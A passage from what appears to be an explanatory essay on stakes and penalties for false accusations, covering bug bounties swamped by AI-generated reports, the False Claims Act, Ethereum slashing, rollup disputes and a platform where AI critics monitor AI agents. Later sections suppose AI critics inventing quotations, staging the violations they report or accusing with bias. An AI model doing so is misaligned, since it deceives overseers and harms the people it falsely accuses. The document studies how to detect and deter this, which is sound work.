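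Thresholds of 1% or 2% can be right when finding a flaw is valuable. Suppose a project pays $5,000 for a report of a flaw, finding the flaw is worth $10,000 to the project, and two hours of checking cost $200. The formula for matching the critic's threshold to the designer's gives a deposit of 5,000 × 200/9,800, or about $102. Cohen's round number is therefore reasonable for a bounty of that size. It would be too low for a project whose maintainers couldn't spend any more hours checking reports, whatever they were paid.

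Cohen wants projects to return the deposit for any report that is "at all earnest", even if it is mistaken. Cantina, a platform for blockchain security, already runs such a scheme. Under its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, Cantina refunds honest reporters whose reports are rejected, but not those who send spam, AI-generated reports or exaggerated claims of severity. The amounts vary by program, and Cantina's examples are $10 and $100. Generous refunds weaken the deterrent. The report with a 1% chance of winning a $5,000 bounty becomes worth sending again if the project keeps fewer than about half of the deposits on failed reports. If people argue too much about who was earnest, Cohen would turn the deposit into a fee.

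HackenProof, another bounty platform, calls its charge a fee, but it works as a deposit. Under HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, reporters in its bounty programs get the money back if the program pays them or if they were second to report a real flaw. This deposit is stricter than Cantina's. A smaller charge can require more confidence from the sender if the reward is also smaller. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report, a tenth of Cohen's $100, and paying $20 for a real bug. A sender would need to be 50% sure to break even, about 25 times the threshold for a $100 deposit against a $5,000 bounty.

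### Ethereum's burn and the demand for proof

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, requires reporters to burn some ETH, the blockchain's currency, before sending a report. Burning ETH puts it permanently out of use, so nobody receives the fee. In guidance written for AI agents, the Foundation calls the burn "small" and warns that there are no refunds, but doesn't give the amount or the date the charge began. The main rules of the bounty, last updated on May 20, 2026, don't mention a burn, so it may be newer than that. The Foundation doesn't appear to have published any figures on the burn's effect, and it still warns on its submission form of slow replies because of "a large increase in reports".

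A small burn does little to deter long-shot claims on the largest prizes. The Ethereum Foundation pays up to $2,000 for a minor flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one. A $100 burn would stop reports of minor flaws with less than a 5% chance of success, but a report of a critical flaw would be worth sending even with a one in 10,000 chance. Stopping reports with a 1% chance of winning $1 million would take a $10,000 burn, which would also keep out most students and hobbyists.

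For big claims, then, the Foundation has to rely on its other rule, which requires reporters to supply a demonstration that others can reproduce. For most flaws this means starting a small test network, or running a standard test of the blockchain's state, and showing the failure from beginning to end. A unit test, which exercises one piece of code in isolation, isn't enough. The Foundation discards reports without a demonstration and doesn't reply to them.

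This rule makes false reports hard to submit and true ones fairly easy, because people can usually reproduce a real flaw but not an imaginary one. A flat charge is the same for both. Judging is also quicker, provided the judge runs the demonstration. The fake debugging log sent to curl would have fooled anyone who only read it. One reader of Cohen's post, who had seen a security contest with hundreds of reports and only a few valid ones, warned that chatbots tend to supply "simulations" in Python that are hard to follow or refute. Ethereum mostly avoids this problem by requiring demonstrations on a real test network.

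The guidance also lists the checks an AI agent should make before it confirms a flaw: that the target is covered, that the flaw is serious enough and that the demonstration works when repeated. The Foundation has needed such checks itself, because its own AI agents found real bugs but most of their findings were false positives, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026). A platform that polices AI agents can require a repeatable demonstration only where there is something to run, because a test network can't show that an agent went beyond what its user meant.

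### Minimum success rates

Sherlock, a company that organizes security reviews of blockchain software, once charged a cash penalty for invalid reports in its audit contests, where many researchers examine the same code. In 2023 it replaced the penalty with two rules based on a researcher's record, which it describes in *Meeting the Payout Criteria*. A researcher must have submitted at least two valid reports, and at least 20% of the researcher's reports must be valid. Sherlock withholds all payments until the researcher meets both conditions, then releases them in full. When it made the change it was receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest, so the cash penalty can't have been much of a deterrent, though Sherlock doesn't give its size.

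The 20% rule allows four invalid reports for each valid one. A researcher with 10 valid reports out of 20 can send 30 more invalid ones at no cost, which lowers the share of valid reports to 20%. One more invalid report then freezes every payment. A deposit charges for each false alarm separately, so even a researcher with an excellent record has a reason to hold back a poor report.

A 20% minimum is also quite demanding. curl's reporters, taken together, would have failed it even in the good years. A batch of 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, an AI tool that looks for flaws in open-source code, would have failed it too. Stenberg confirmed only five of them, or 11%, as vulnerabilities, but another 36 were ordinary bugs and four were of no use.

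Sherlock now lists its audit contests, including these rules, as deprecated. For its bug bounties, it has gone back to requiring deposits of money. Sherlock's *Web3 Bug Bounty Programs Explained* describes a deposit of $250 per submission, returned if the report is valid. Sherlock currently tells researchers that most of its programs require a deposit and that the amount depends on the program. Under Sherlock's *Platform Rules*, researchers who report a flaw that is already public don't get the deposit back, even though the flaw is real.

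### New accounts

Reputation rules fail against anyone who can easily start again with a new account. Someone who loses an account loses at most the effort needed to build another of the same standing. Replacing a new account with no record takes almost no effort, which is why curl's bans didn't work.

In July, GitHub began requiring a minimum reputation score for its public program. Newcomers below the threshold get up to four initial submissions. An operator whose reports each have a 1% chance of success can send 100 of them by opening 25 accounts, unless something else ties the accounts together. Reputation matters far more to people who already have one. GitHub also runs a private program for proven researchers, which pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw, compared with $5,000 in the public program. A member who finds two such flaws a year would lose $30,000 a year if they were removed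 and had to start over.

Sherlock's requirement of two valid reports was aimed at people with many accounts. If somebody sends ten reports from each account, and each report has a 1% chance of being valid, only about one account in 230 will reach two. But the rule also withholds payment from an honest newcomer who makes a single important discovery, until they submit a second valid report. This is a real loss for a project like curl, where, according to Stenberg, most reports come from first-time reporters.

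Checking identity only at payment doesn't solve the problem. The Ethereum Foundation accepts reports under a pseudonym but needs a real name before it pays, so it learns who sent the winning report but not who sent the 99 losing ones. A platform could check identity before the first submission, but that would put off people who prefer to stay anonymous.

Splitting reports across many accounts does not reduce the deposits lost. If each failed report forfeits a $100 deposit, a hundred reports with 99 failures lose $9,900 whether they come from one account or a hundred. Blockchain protocols rely on confiscating deposits, known as slashing, for the same reason. Reputation scores that AI agents give one another are reliable only to the extent that new agents are hard to create.

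### The case against charging

People kept suggesting that Stenberg charge for reports, but he decided that dropping the bounty was better. Taking payments from many countries is complicated, and refunds, disputed card payments and complaints create more work. A charge would also exclude some people who have found real flaws. He hasn't ruled out charging later.

A platform can take over most of the paperwork. Cantina collects deposits through Stripe, a payment company, and keeps each researcher's balance. If reporters burn cryptocurrency instead, nobody has to issue refunds, but the reporters need to own some first. The more serious objection is that charging excludes poorer reporters. Even someone who is 90% sure of a flaw has to find $100 first, which is a lot of money in many countries.

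But ending a bounty also drives people away. With a $5,000 bounty, the reporter who is 90% sure expects $4,490 under a $100 deposit and $4,400 under a $100 fee, but nothing without a bounty. Other organizations have made the same choice as curl. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April 2026 (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*), and in October Google paused cash rewards for reports on open-source software (TechSpot, *Google pauses bug bounties for open source*, 2026). ZCG, the committee that gives grants for work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, closed its bounty because it no longer wanted to pay for a "disclosure lottery". One reader replied that people who can't earn money by reporting a flaw will look for ways to exploit it.

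GitHub gives merchandise instead of cash for low-risk findings, but cutting a reward without charging anything does little to discourage reports that are unlikely to be valid. A 1% chance of $250 is still worth $2.50 on average, and an automated report may cost a few cents to produce.

Charging a deposit while paying no reward would be the worst combination. If the reward is zero, the break-even probability for any deposit is 100%, so a volunteer with any doubt loses money on average by reporting. Credit is also worth something to reporters. One spent more than four months pressing for an official entry in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, for a flaw that curl considered too minor. But hardly anyone would put a price on that credit in advance, so a project that can't afford rewards probably shouldn't ask for deposits either.

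Cohen also warns that a swindler could announce a bounty for a worthless project full of holes, collect the deposits and never pay. A thousand reports with $100 deposits would bring in $100,000. Burning the deposits would remove the profit, as would giving them to charity, which a reader of his post suggested. Neither would stop a project from rejecting a true report to avoid paying the bounty. In the running example, that saves the project $5,000, far more than the $100 it could gain by keeping the deposit.

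A platform that keeps deposits can earn more by rejecting a report than by accepting it. In a proposal to the cryptocurrency project Superfluid, Sherlock explained that the $250 deposit pays the auditors who check the report. Sherlock also charges its client 10% of each bounty. On a $5,000 bounty it collects $500 for a valid report, twice what it would keep from an invalid one, but on bounties below $2,500 it collects more from a rejection. Sherlock warns that a judge employed by the platform may be biased and lets either side appeal, but the appeal costs $1,000, which nobody would pay just to recover a $250 deposit.

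Confusion can harm researchers as much as dishonesty can. After ZCG closed its program, a researcher who described several accepted findings wrote that the maintainers referred questions about payment to the committee, which under its own rules didn't resolve disputes. If the program had required deposits, that researcher might also have had money locked up.

### Who pays when the reporter is an AI agent

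So far, people have paid the charge, even when an AI tool wrote the report. According to Computing, experienced developers have built fully automated systems that scan code and submit the results, and a security executive told the Financial Times that these systems cause "absolute carnage". Nobody might read such a report before it is submitted, but a person still has to pay the deposit.

When an AI agent files the report, the simplest choice is to charge its operator. GitHub already holds human researchers responsible for the accuracy of their reports, though it welcomes their use of AI tools. Charging the operator gives the right incentive if the operator also decides how sure the agent must be before it reports a problem. An operator who rents a scanner may not control that threshold, and would benefit from a contract that makes the vendor bear part of the loss.

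A prepaid budget limits the damage from false reports. Cantina and HackenProof both draw on account balances, so an agent with no money left can't submit. Suppose the operator puts in $1,000, each report requires a $100 deposit that is refunded if the report is right, and rewards aren't added to the balance. An agent that is right 15% of the time can send about 12 reports before the money runs out, while one that is right 90% of the time can send about 100. If the $100 were a nonrefundable fee, both would stop after ten. A deposit thus lets accurate agents submit more reports, even if the model doesn't respond to penalties, as many of the models in the experiments described earlier did not. If the platform holds each deposit until the verdict, the budget also caps the number of open reports. The budget doesn't make the agent submit its ten strongest suspicions rather than its first ten, so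 the operator needs a separate program to rank them.

The platform HackenProof may cover the charge for a researcher among its top 100 who has an urgent finding but no funds. The researcher then in effect stakes their rank instead of money, which is reasonable for someone who has spent years earning it.

An insurer could also put up the deposit in return for a premium, although nobody appears to sell such cover yet. If an agent is wrong 85% of the time, insuring a $100 deposit costs the insurer an average of $85 per report, compared with $10 for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time. If premiums depended on an agent's record, more accurate agents would pay less. A flat annual premium would give the operator no reason to prevent the next false alarm. Operators with bad records would also reapply as newcomers, so the insurer would have to charge all newcomers for that risk. At curl's 2025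 failure rate, a newcomer would pay at least $95 to insure a $100 deposit.

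## Choosing which failed accusations to punish

A designer can punish every failed accusation, only careless ones, or only those made in bad faith, where the accuser knew the claim was false or had some purpose other than exposing a fault. Under the formulas for setting a stake, the critic loses something every time the judge rejects an accusation. Some schemes are more lenient, such as Cantina's, which returns the deposits of bug reporters who were honest but wrong.

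Punishing every failed accusation is simplest, because the judge only has to decide whether the accusation was right. But it takes money from critics that are doing what the designer asked. The designer of the example platform wants to hear every suspicion above 21%, including the many that turn out to be wrong.

Excusing all honest mistakes encourages too many weak accusations. Suppose a critic loses nothing on a rejected accusation as long as it first ran a $2 check. With a $50 reward, running the check and accusing is profitable whenever the critic starts out more than 4% sure. At 4%, 25 accusations produce one catch worth $400, while the designer pays $500 to investigate them and suffers $1,920 of harm from the 24 false alarms. A scheme that punishes only carelessness or bad faith therefore needs another way to discourage weak accusations.

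### How the False Claims Act handles an accusation

The US False Claims Act is a large, long-running scheme of this forgiving kind. People who knowingly defraud the federal government owe it three times the damage plus penalties, and a relator can sue them on its behalf. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the relator files the complaint under seal and gives the government a copy, along with nearly all the important evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good reason, so the government can examine the accusation before it becomes public. The accused doesn't have to respond until the court lifts the seal.

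The government then decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds, depending on how much they contributed, or at most 10% if the case rests mainly on public information from other people. If the government declines, the relator may continue alone for 25% to 30%. A losing defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees.

The government can have a case dismissed over the relator's objection, and a relator can't drop one without written consent from the court and the Attorney General. Older English schemes show why such control is useful. Informers could sue under many statutes and keep part of the penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013), some threatened to sue under forgotten laws unless they were paid. Some offenders got friends to sue them first, which blocked everyone else from suing. An AI platform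 that counts only rejected accusations would be open to the same abuses, because a critic could take the accused's money and withdraw before any verdict. It should record withdrawals and forbid private settlements.

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 30, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. This was a record, up from 980 the year before. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* give these amounts for relators' suits:

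| | Year to September 2025 | Since October 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Recovered where the government pursued the case | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Recovered where it declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Awarded to relators | $0.33 billion | $10.0 billion |

The government hasn't yet collected all of this money, because about $2.8 billion of the year's total comes from three verdicts under appeal (Jones Day, *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Relators receive their shares only as the government collects, which helps explain why their awards for 2025 look small. Cases the government declined have produced about 13% of the money from relators' suits since 1986, so a refusal to take over a case doesn't mean the accusation is worthless. The tables don't count failed suits, so they can't show what share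 of relators' accusations are right.

The scheme also faces a constitutional challenge. On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that relators are improperly appointed government officers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). The court sent other objections back to the trial court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts.

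### When a losing relator pays

Under section 3730(d)(4) of the Act, a court may order a losing relator to pay the defendant's reasonable legal fees and expenses, but only if the government declined to take over the case and the court finds that the claim was "clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious, or brought primarily for purposes of harassment". A relator whose case the government took over does not face this penalty, even if the case fails.

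When the government itself sues and loses, it can owe the defendant's fees unless it shows that its position was "substantially justified". *Motion For Over $2M In Attorney Fees Denied In FCA Cardiac Catheterizations* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a cardiology practice failed to recover more than $2 million in fees because the government's accusation of unnecessary procedures met that test. A relator who loses can owe fees only if the court finds the claim hopeless or abusive.

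The penalty does little to discourage suits that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a suit that the government has declined would recover $10 million, of which the relator would receive at least $2.5 million, and the defendant's fees are $500,000. Leaving aside the relator's own costs, a suit would need about a 17% chance of winning to be worthwhile if every losing relator had to pay those fees, but only about a 1% chance if one loser in 20 had to pay. The relator's own legal costs may therefore deter weak cases more than the penalty does.

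In 1995 Jack Grynberg, an engineer and gas producer, sued 70 companies, alleging that they undermeasured gas from federal and Indian land to pay lower royalties. A court dismissed the suit because he hadn't specified which company had done what, or where. Grynberg then filed 73 suits against more than 300 companies, alleging that every company had used each of more than 20 methods of cheating.

To show where the cheating happened, Grynberg attached tables based on government data. The data gave each gas buyer's name and number and a separate number for whoever paid the royalties. Grynberg left out the buyers' numbers, so the buyers he was suing appeared to be the companies that owed the royalties, though often they weren't. The trial court relied on the tables when it let the suits go ahead. State regulators had told Grynberg that the claims were baseless, and in 1994 his own lawyer had written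 that they didn't have "a shred of real live evidence" against one of the companies.

The trial court eventually awarded 35 groups of defendants nearly $17 million. *In re Natural Gas Royalties Qui Tam Litigation* (Judge Matheson, 2017) upheld about $5.5 million of that for the seven groups still contesting the main award. The appeals court reversed about $1 million in fees for an earlier appeal, because the trial court had no authority to award them. This ruling came eight years after the appeals court had confirmed that the suits failed, so an inquiry into fault can become a long case of its own.

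Thomas Ubl accused a former employer, IIF Data Solutions, of overcharging the government for staff. On the day the trial was due to start, the two sides agreed to settle for $8.9 million. The government rejected the deal, partly because it suspected that Ubl would get $1.2 million and the government would get a debt it could never collect. IIF later won the trial. The judge found Ubl "inherently unbelievable" and ordered him to pay IIF $501,546.

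Chief Judge Traxler (2011), in *United States v. IIF Data Solutions*, reversed that order because some of the evidence didn't depend on Ubl's honesty. IIF had billed for work by the owner's son, a recent high school graduate with five months' experience, in a job that required a degree or four years' experience. The jury probably decided that IIF had made honest mistakes, but it could reasonably have decided otherwise. An AI critic with a poor reputation should likewise not be penalized for a failed accusation when evidence that doesn't depend on its honesty could reasonably have supported the accusation.

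Paul Atkinson claimed that a shipbuilder and a bank had conspired to leave the US Navy without proper security for a contract to build oil tankers. The case lasted 13 years and involved almost 50,000 pages of documents and 24 depositions (interviews under oath). Atkinson lost, and the defendants asked for their legal fees. In *US Ex Rel. Atkinson v. Pennsylvania Shipbuilding*, Judge Yohn (2007) refused because the claim had been detailed enough to survive an early challenge, its key weakness emerged only after both sides had exchanged evidence, and the appeal depended on a legal question that the appeals court had never decided. The government had also spent more than two years considering whether to join the case.

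Yohn also gave weight to the fact that Atkinson had spent roughly $500,000 of his own money. The spending is evidence that Atkinson was sincere, since people rarely spend so much on a claim they think is hopeless. It is weaker evidence that the claim was reasonable, because stubborn people also spend a lot on bad cases.

Judges often disagree about where the line falls. In *Cheryl Nolte Barnes v. Clark County* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reversed an award of $283,251 because the trial judge had treated a failed claim as automatically frivolous. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of about $480,000 in a dispute over Medicare audits (Fifth Circuit, 2026; Law360, *5th Circuit Affirms Attorney Fee Award Of Over $479,000 In ‘Frivolous’ FCA*, 2026). Because appeals courts overturned the awards against Ubl and Barnes, relators face a more lenient standard than trial rulings alone would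 suggest.

A relator can also create the violation it reports. Omni Healthcare, a Florida medical practice, accused the laboratory MD Labs of billing Medicare, the public health insurance program, for unnecessary urine tests. Omni's owner, Craig Deligdish, had told staff to order the expensive version of the test even when Omni's clinicians had chosen a cheaper one, and he later admitted doing this to strengthen the case. Between 2017 and 2019 Omni sent MD Labs nearly 600 orders for urine tests. On several occasions it had ten laboratories test the same sample.

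Omni lost because it couldn't show that MD Labs knew the tests were unnecessary. Judge Thompson (2025), in *United States ex rel. Omni Healthcare Inc. v. MD Spine Solutions LLC*, upheld that result on appeal. MD Labs never argued that the claim was frivolous, but Judge Saris (2025), in *OMNI Healthcare, Inc. v. MD Spine Solutions LLC*, found it vexatious and ordered Omni to pay legal fees, in an amount to be set after the appeal. A standard based only on the strength of the evidence could have missed the abuse, because the tests and the bills were real. Other claims in the same suit had led to a settlement, worth up to $16 million by Omni's account. An accuser can be right about one fault and manufacture another, so a platform has to judge each accusation separately.

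### Penalties for repeated or dishonest accusations

Some rules penalize a pattern of failed accusations instead of examining one failure in depth. Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones. In deciding whether to suspend someone, the platform considers the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices that person sent, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent. Considering the share as well as the number protects people who send many notices and are usually right.

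The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers part of the penalties it collects. It can permanently bar someone who files three frivolous applications for an award, but its staff first gives the person a chance to withdraw them. This rule covers requests for payment, so it doesn't stop people from sending weak tips. An AI platform whose main expense is investigating accusations would have to apply such a rule to the accusations themselves.

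A penalty is weak if it depends on what the accuser knew, as US copyright law shows. Someone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that online material infringes copyright owes damages to those harmed, but courts have protected people who sincerely believed the infringement notices they sent, even if that belief was unreasonable. In a dispute over a home video of a child dancing to a Prince song, an appeals court held that the sender had to consider whether the use was lawful, but it still judged the sender by what it actually believed. A company that sends notices automatically can often say truthfully that nobody there knew a particular notice was wrong, and the operator of an AI critic could say the same about a false accusation.

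Ancient Athens punished prosecutors who lost badly. In most public cases, a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes paid 1,000 drachmas and could lose the right to bring such cases again. With five AI judges, this rule would punish only a critic that got no votes. If each judge independently upholds a false accusation 10% of the time, 59% of false accusations would be punished. An accusation that each judge is equally likely to uphold or reject would be punished only 3% of the time. These percentages don't apply to five copies of one model, which would tend to make the same mistakes.

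### Economic models and a laboratory test

Economic models of whistleblowing often leave out careless accusers. In the model of Buccirossi and colleagues, employees know the truth, so a failed report is either a lie or the court's mistake. Punishing every failed report therefore makes more sense there than it does for an AI critic. In a 2016 theory of whistleblower rewards, the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati weighs a reward's benefit to law enforcement against the risk of false reports. The case for a large reward weakens as that risk grows.

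Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested two fault standards in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. The standards determined which employees were protected from retaliation, which is similar to deciding which accusers keep their stake. Under the lenient standard, employees could get protection by claiming to believe that a violation had occurred. Under the strict standard, the facts had to support the report.

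The lenient standard produced more reports, both true and false. The false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. These problems were smaller under the strict standard. People in a short experiment may not behave like AI critics, but the prosecutors' reaction is relevant wherever investigators have limited time, because excusing too many false alarms can make true accusations less effective.

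### Judging an AI critic's fault

It is hard to prove that a model acted in bad faith. Courts can question a relator under oath, and Grynberg helped the defendants by admitting that he had no evidence on particular points. If a judge asks a model why it made an accusation, the model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the actual cause. The operator's motive may be easier to find. For example, the operator might have told the critic to concentrate on a competitor or rewarded it for every competitor suspended.

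Carelessness is easier to judge because software can record everything the critic opened, ran and received. A platform could find that a critic "made no effort to check" if any of the following is true:

- It never opened the record it cites, or it quotes words that aren't there.
- It doesn't identify the particular action and the rule that the action broke.
- It skipped a check that the platform requires for that kind of accusation, such as rerunning a failed test.
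- It repeats an accusation that the judge has already rejected, with no new evidence or argument.

Grynberg's first suit would have failed the second test. Altering the tables should bring a separate and heavier penalty, one for hiding or changing evidence that counts against the accusation. A judge can apply that penalty by comparing the accusation with the original record, without determining what the critic intended. The platform has to keep that record itself. Grynberg claimed to have lost the original government data during a move, and the defendants had to request it again before they could expose the missing numbers.

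A critic or its operator will learn to satisfy any fixed list of checks, perhaps by running a test and ignoring the result. The platform can look for this by counting how often a check leads the critic to drop a suspicion. If the weak critic in the running example, which is usually wrong, still makes all 58 of its daily accusations after checking, either the check is useless or the critic is ignoring the results.

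Staging a violation should be a separate offense. The platform could also use the logs to check whether the critic, or another agent under the same operator, requested the action that the critic later reported. If so, the platform should pay no reward, except in authorized tests where it has agreed to planted faults.

A platform can also test a critic for bias in a way no court could test a person, by giving it the same record several times and changing only the name of the accused. If the critic accuses a competitor in 18 of 20 runs and an unrelated company in three of 20, the name is biasing its accusations, though the bias could have come from training without anyone intending it. The platform needs the exact version of the critic that made the original accusation, because otherwise the operator could submit a less biased one.

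Past errors are useful evidence if the platform compares them with the accuracy it required. A critic that is right 21% of the time, the minimum the designer accepts, has a 49% chance of failing three times in a row. Banning critics after three ordinary failures in a row would therefore remove about half of such critics within their first three accusations. Twenty failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so they would justify a closer look, but three accusations with invented quotations would be enough to justify one.

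### Combining a small stake with a larger penalty

The platform can combine rules by taking a small stake for every rejected accusation, to discourage weak ones, and adding a larger penalty when the judge also finds bad faith. This helps with the conflict described earlier, in which deterring a rival took a stake of about $117 but honest critics needed one of about $18.

Suppose the platform detects bad faith in half of the rival's rejected accusations and wrongly finds it in 2% of those from honest critics. It could charge $14 for every rejected accusation and another $206 when it detects bad faith. The rival would then lose an average of $117 per rejection (14 + 0.5 × 206), and an honest critic would lose about $18 (14 + 0.02 × 206). These penalties meet both requirements without a better judge or a larger reward.

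The result depends on how well the platform can distinguish bad faith from honest error. With these amounts, its rate of finding bad faith must be at least 6.4 times as high for the rival as for honest critics. If it detects half of the rival's bad-faith accusations but wrongly blames 10% of the honest failures, no combination of the two charges works. The platform would also have to hold the full $220 in advance or be able to collect it from an operator.

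Looking for fault would also add more than eight hours of work on an average day if a person spent ten minutes on each of the 49 or 50 accusations that fail. A program could check quotations, required tests and repeated claims in every failed case, and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Before imposing the $206 penalty, that person should let the operator answer the specific finding, because a genuine quotation can look invented if the critic and the platform saved different versions of the record.

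## Settling disputes and keeping checkers at work

Deciding whether an accuser was careless or dishonest takes time, but it is unnecessary when a program can immediately check whether the accusation is true. The Ethereum blockchain checks reports of misbehaving validators this way. The reporter puts up no stake and receives a small reward.

Ethereum's validators check and approve new blocks of transactions. Each deposits at least 32 ETH and signs every block or vote it sends. Ethereum's guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists three offenses that lead to slashing: proposing two different blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another, which amounts to changing history. Each offense leaves two conflicting signed messages that any computer on the network can compare. An accuser would have to forge a validator's signature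 to frame it, so accusers don't need to put up a stake to deter false accusations.

The Pectra upgrade of May 7, 2025 changed the amounts. Just before the upgrade, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the validator's effective balance (the part of its deposit that counts), or 1 ETH for a standard validator (Modali and Natale, 2025, *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*). Under Ethereum's current specification, *Electra*, the initial penalty and the reward for a report are each 1/4,096 of that balance. That is about 0.008 ETH on a 32 ETH balance and 0.5 ETH on the new maximum of 2,048 ETH.

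Removing the validator takes about 36 days, during which it keeps losing small amounts. The heavier punishment comes halfway through, when it loses a further share of its balance equal to three times the fraction of all staked ETH slashed around the same time. Each offender loses 3% if the offenders together hold 1% of the stake, and everything if they hold a third, which is enough to attack the network.

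Ethereum's specification allows a separate payment to whoever found the evidence of an offense, but in practice the validator that puts the report in a block gets the whole reward. According to *Slashing*, a chapter of eth2book.info's technical guide to Ethereum, that validator could easily copy someone else's report and claim the finder's share. Enough volunteers look for offenses anyway, and the network needs only one of them.

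Other kinds of misconduct leave no such proof. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, contrasts signing two conflicting blocks with censorship, in which a validator deliberately leaves out transactions. No algorithm can prove censorship, so people would have to agree that it happened. Stakes become useful when telling a true accusation from a false one takes judgment or a lot of work. This is why the Ethereum Foundation charges for bug reports, which someone has to read, while the protocol charges nothing for evidence of double-signing.

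### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Some accusations need costly work but no judgment. Optimistic rollups deal with these. A rollup carries out transactions away from the main blockchain, where computing is expensive, and posts the results there. An optimistic one accepts each result unless someone objects. A dispute goes like this:

1. A proposer posts a result and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone can recompute the result and object, usually within seven days.
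3. The challenger puts down a deposit too.
4. The two sides agree on the starting point but not on the result, so the proposer states where the computation stood halfway through. If the challenger agrees with that, the error must be in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first half. They keep halving the disputed part.
5. When one step is left, the main blockchain executes it.
6. Whoever was wrong about that step loses a deposit.

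Thirty halvings are enough to narrow a dispute over a billion-step computation to a single step. Someone who defends a false result must eventually defend a false step, however plausible the rest looks. The judge does almost no work, and its error rates are close to zero.

The winner's share of the deposit varies. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes a version in which a successful challenger gets half of the proposer's deposit and the protocol destroys the other half. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) reports that most rollups pay out all or nearly all of the deposit, but that Arbitrum, one of the largest, guarantees only 1%, though its governing body can award more.

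Landis also considers challengers who object without checking anything. If both deposits are equal and the winner gets half of the loser's, these challengers profit on average only when more than 1/(0.5 + 1), or two thirds, of results are false.

### When honest machines disagree

This procedure doesn't suit neural networks, because two honest operators can run the same network on the same input and get different answers. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and graphics processors (GPUs) differ in the order they use. A judge that required identical outputs would punish honest operators.

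*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows for small differences between outputs. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the model and a tolerance for each operator (a basic operation, such as one matrix multiplication). If a challenger reruns the model and its output differs from the proposer's by more than the tolerance, the proposer divides the network into consecutive pieces. The challenger picks the first piece whose output differs too much, and they repeat this until one operator remains. In tests on four models with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 operators, halving the network each time took 11 to 13 rounds. Over the whole dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as one ordinary run requires.

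To set the tolerances, the researchers ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and compared the results of every operator. They recorded the largest differences at a range of percentiles, so that the tolerances cover both typical and extreme deviations, and multiplied them all by three.

The final operator's output is first checked against a mathematical limit on rounding error, which takes little compute, and the proposer loses if the output falls outside it. If the output falls inside, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the measured tolerances, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for the language models tested. Searches for tiny changes that would alter a model's answer without breaking the limits succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B under the mathematical limit and never under the measured tolerances. None of the honest runs on 1,000 test inputs led to a dispute,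 which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. New kinds of hardware would need their own measurements.

The penalty has to exceed the largest of three amounts:

- what the proposer saves by cheating, divided by the chance of catching a cheat minus the chance of wrongly penalizing an honest proposer
- the challenger's costs, divided by its share of the penalty and by the chance that a true challenge succeeds
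- the committee's total costs, divided by its share of the penalty

Suppose a proposer saves $1 by secretly running a smaller model, and someone checks 5% of results and misses one fraud in 1,000. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least about $20 if honest proposers are never penalized, or $25 if 1% of them are. Suppose also that a challenge costs $3, that five committee members spend $1 each, and that the challenger and the committee each get half of the penalty. The penalty must then be at least $6 to cover the challenger's cost and $10 to cover the committee's. Deterring cheating requires the largest penalty, so it sets the minimum. The proposer's deposit has to be at least as large as the penalty.

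In random audits, committee members get a fixed fee if they clear the proposer and a share of the penalty if they convict. With a $25 penalty, each of the five members would receive $2.50 for a conviction. Unless the fee for clearing the proposer is also $2.50, they earn more from one verdict than the other.

TAO can establish that a company ran the model it promised on the input it was given, but not that the answer was true or harmless. An agent that deleted a customer's records would still pass the check if it was running the right model.

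### Forta's human judges

Some accusations on Forta, a network that monitors blockchains for threats, can only be judged by people. The operators who run its scanning software and the developers who supply its "detection bots" both deposit the network's token, FORT. Under Forta Network's *Slashing Policy*, anyone can accuse them of misconduct or poor work by submitting evidence and a deposit of 1,000 FORT.

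Three arbiters aim to decide each case within ten days, and any two of them can act. If they uphold the accusation, the accuser gets the deposit back and 80% of what the accused loses. If they find that the accuser acted in bad faith or that the evidence was inaccurate or insufficient, the deposit goes to a community treasury. Each arbiter receives 160 FORT per case, whatever the outcome.

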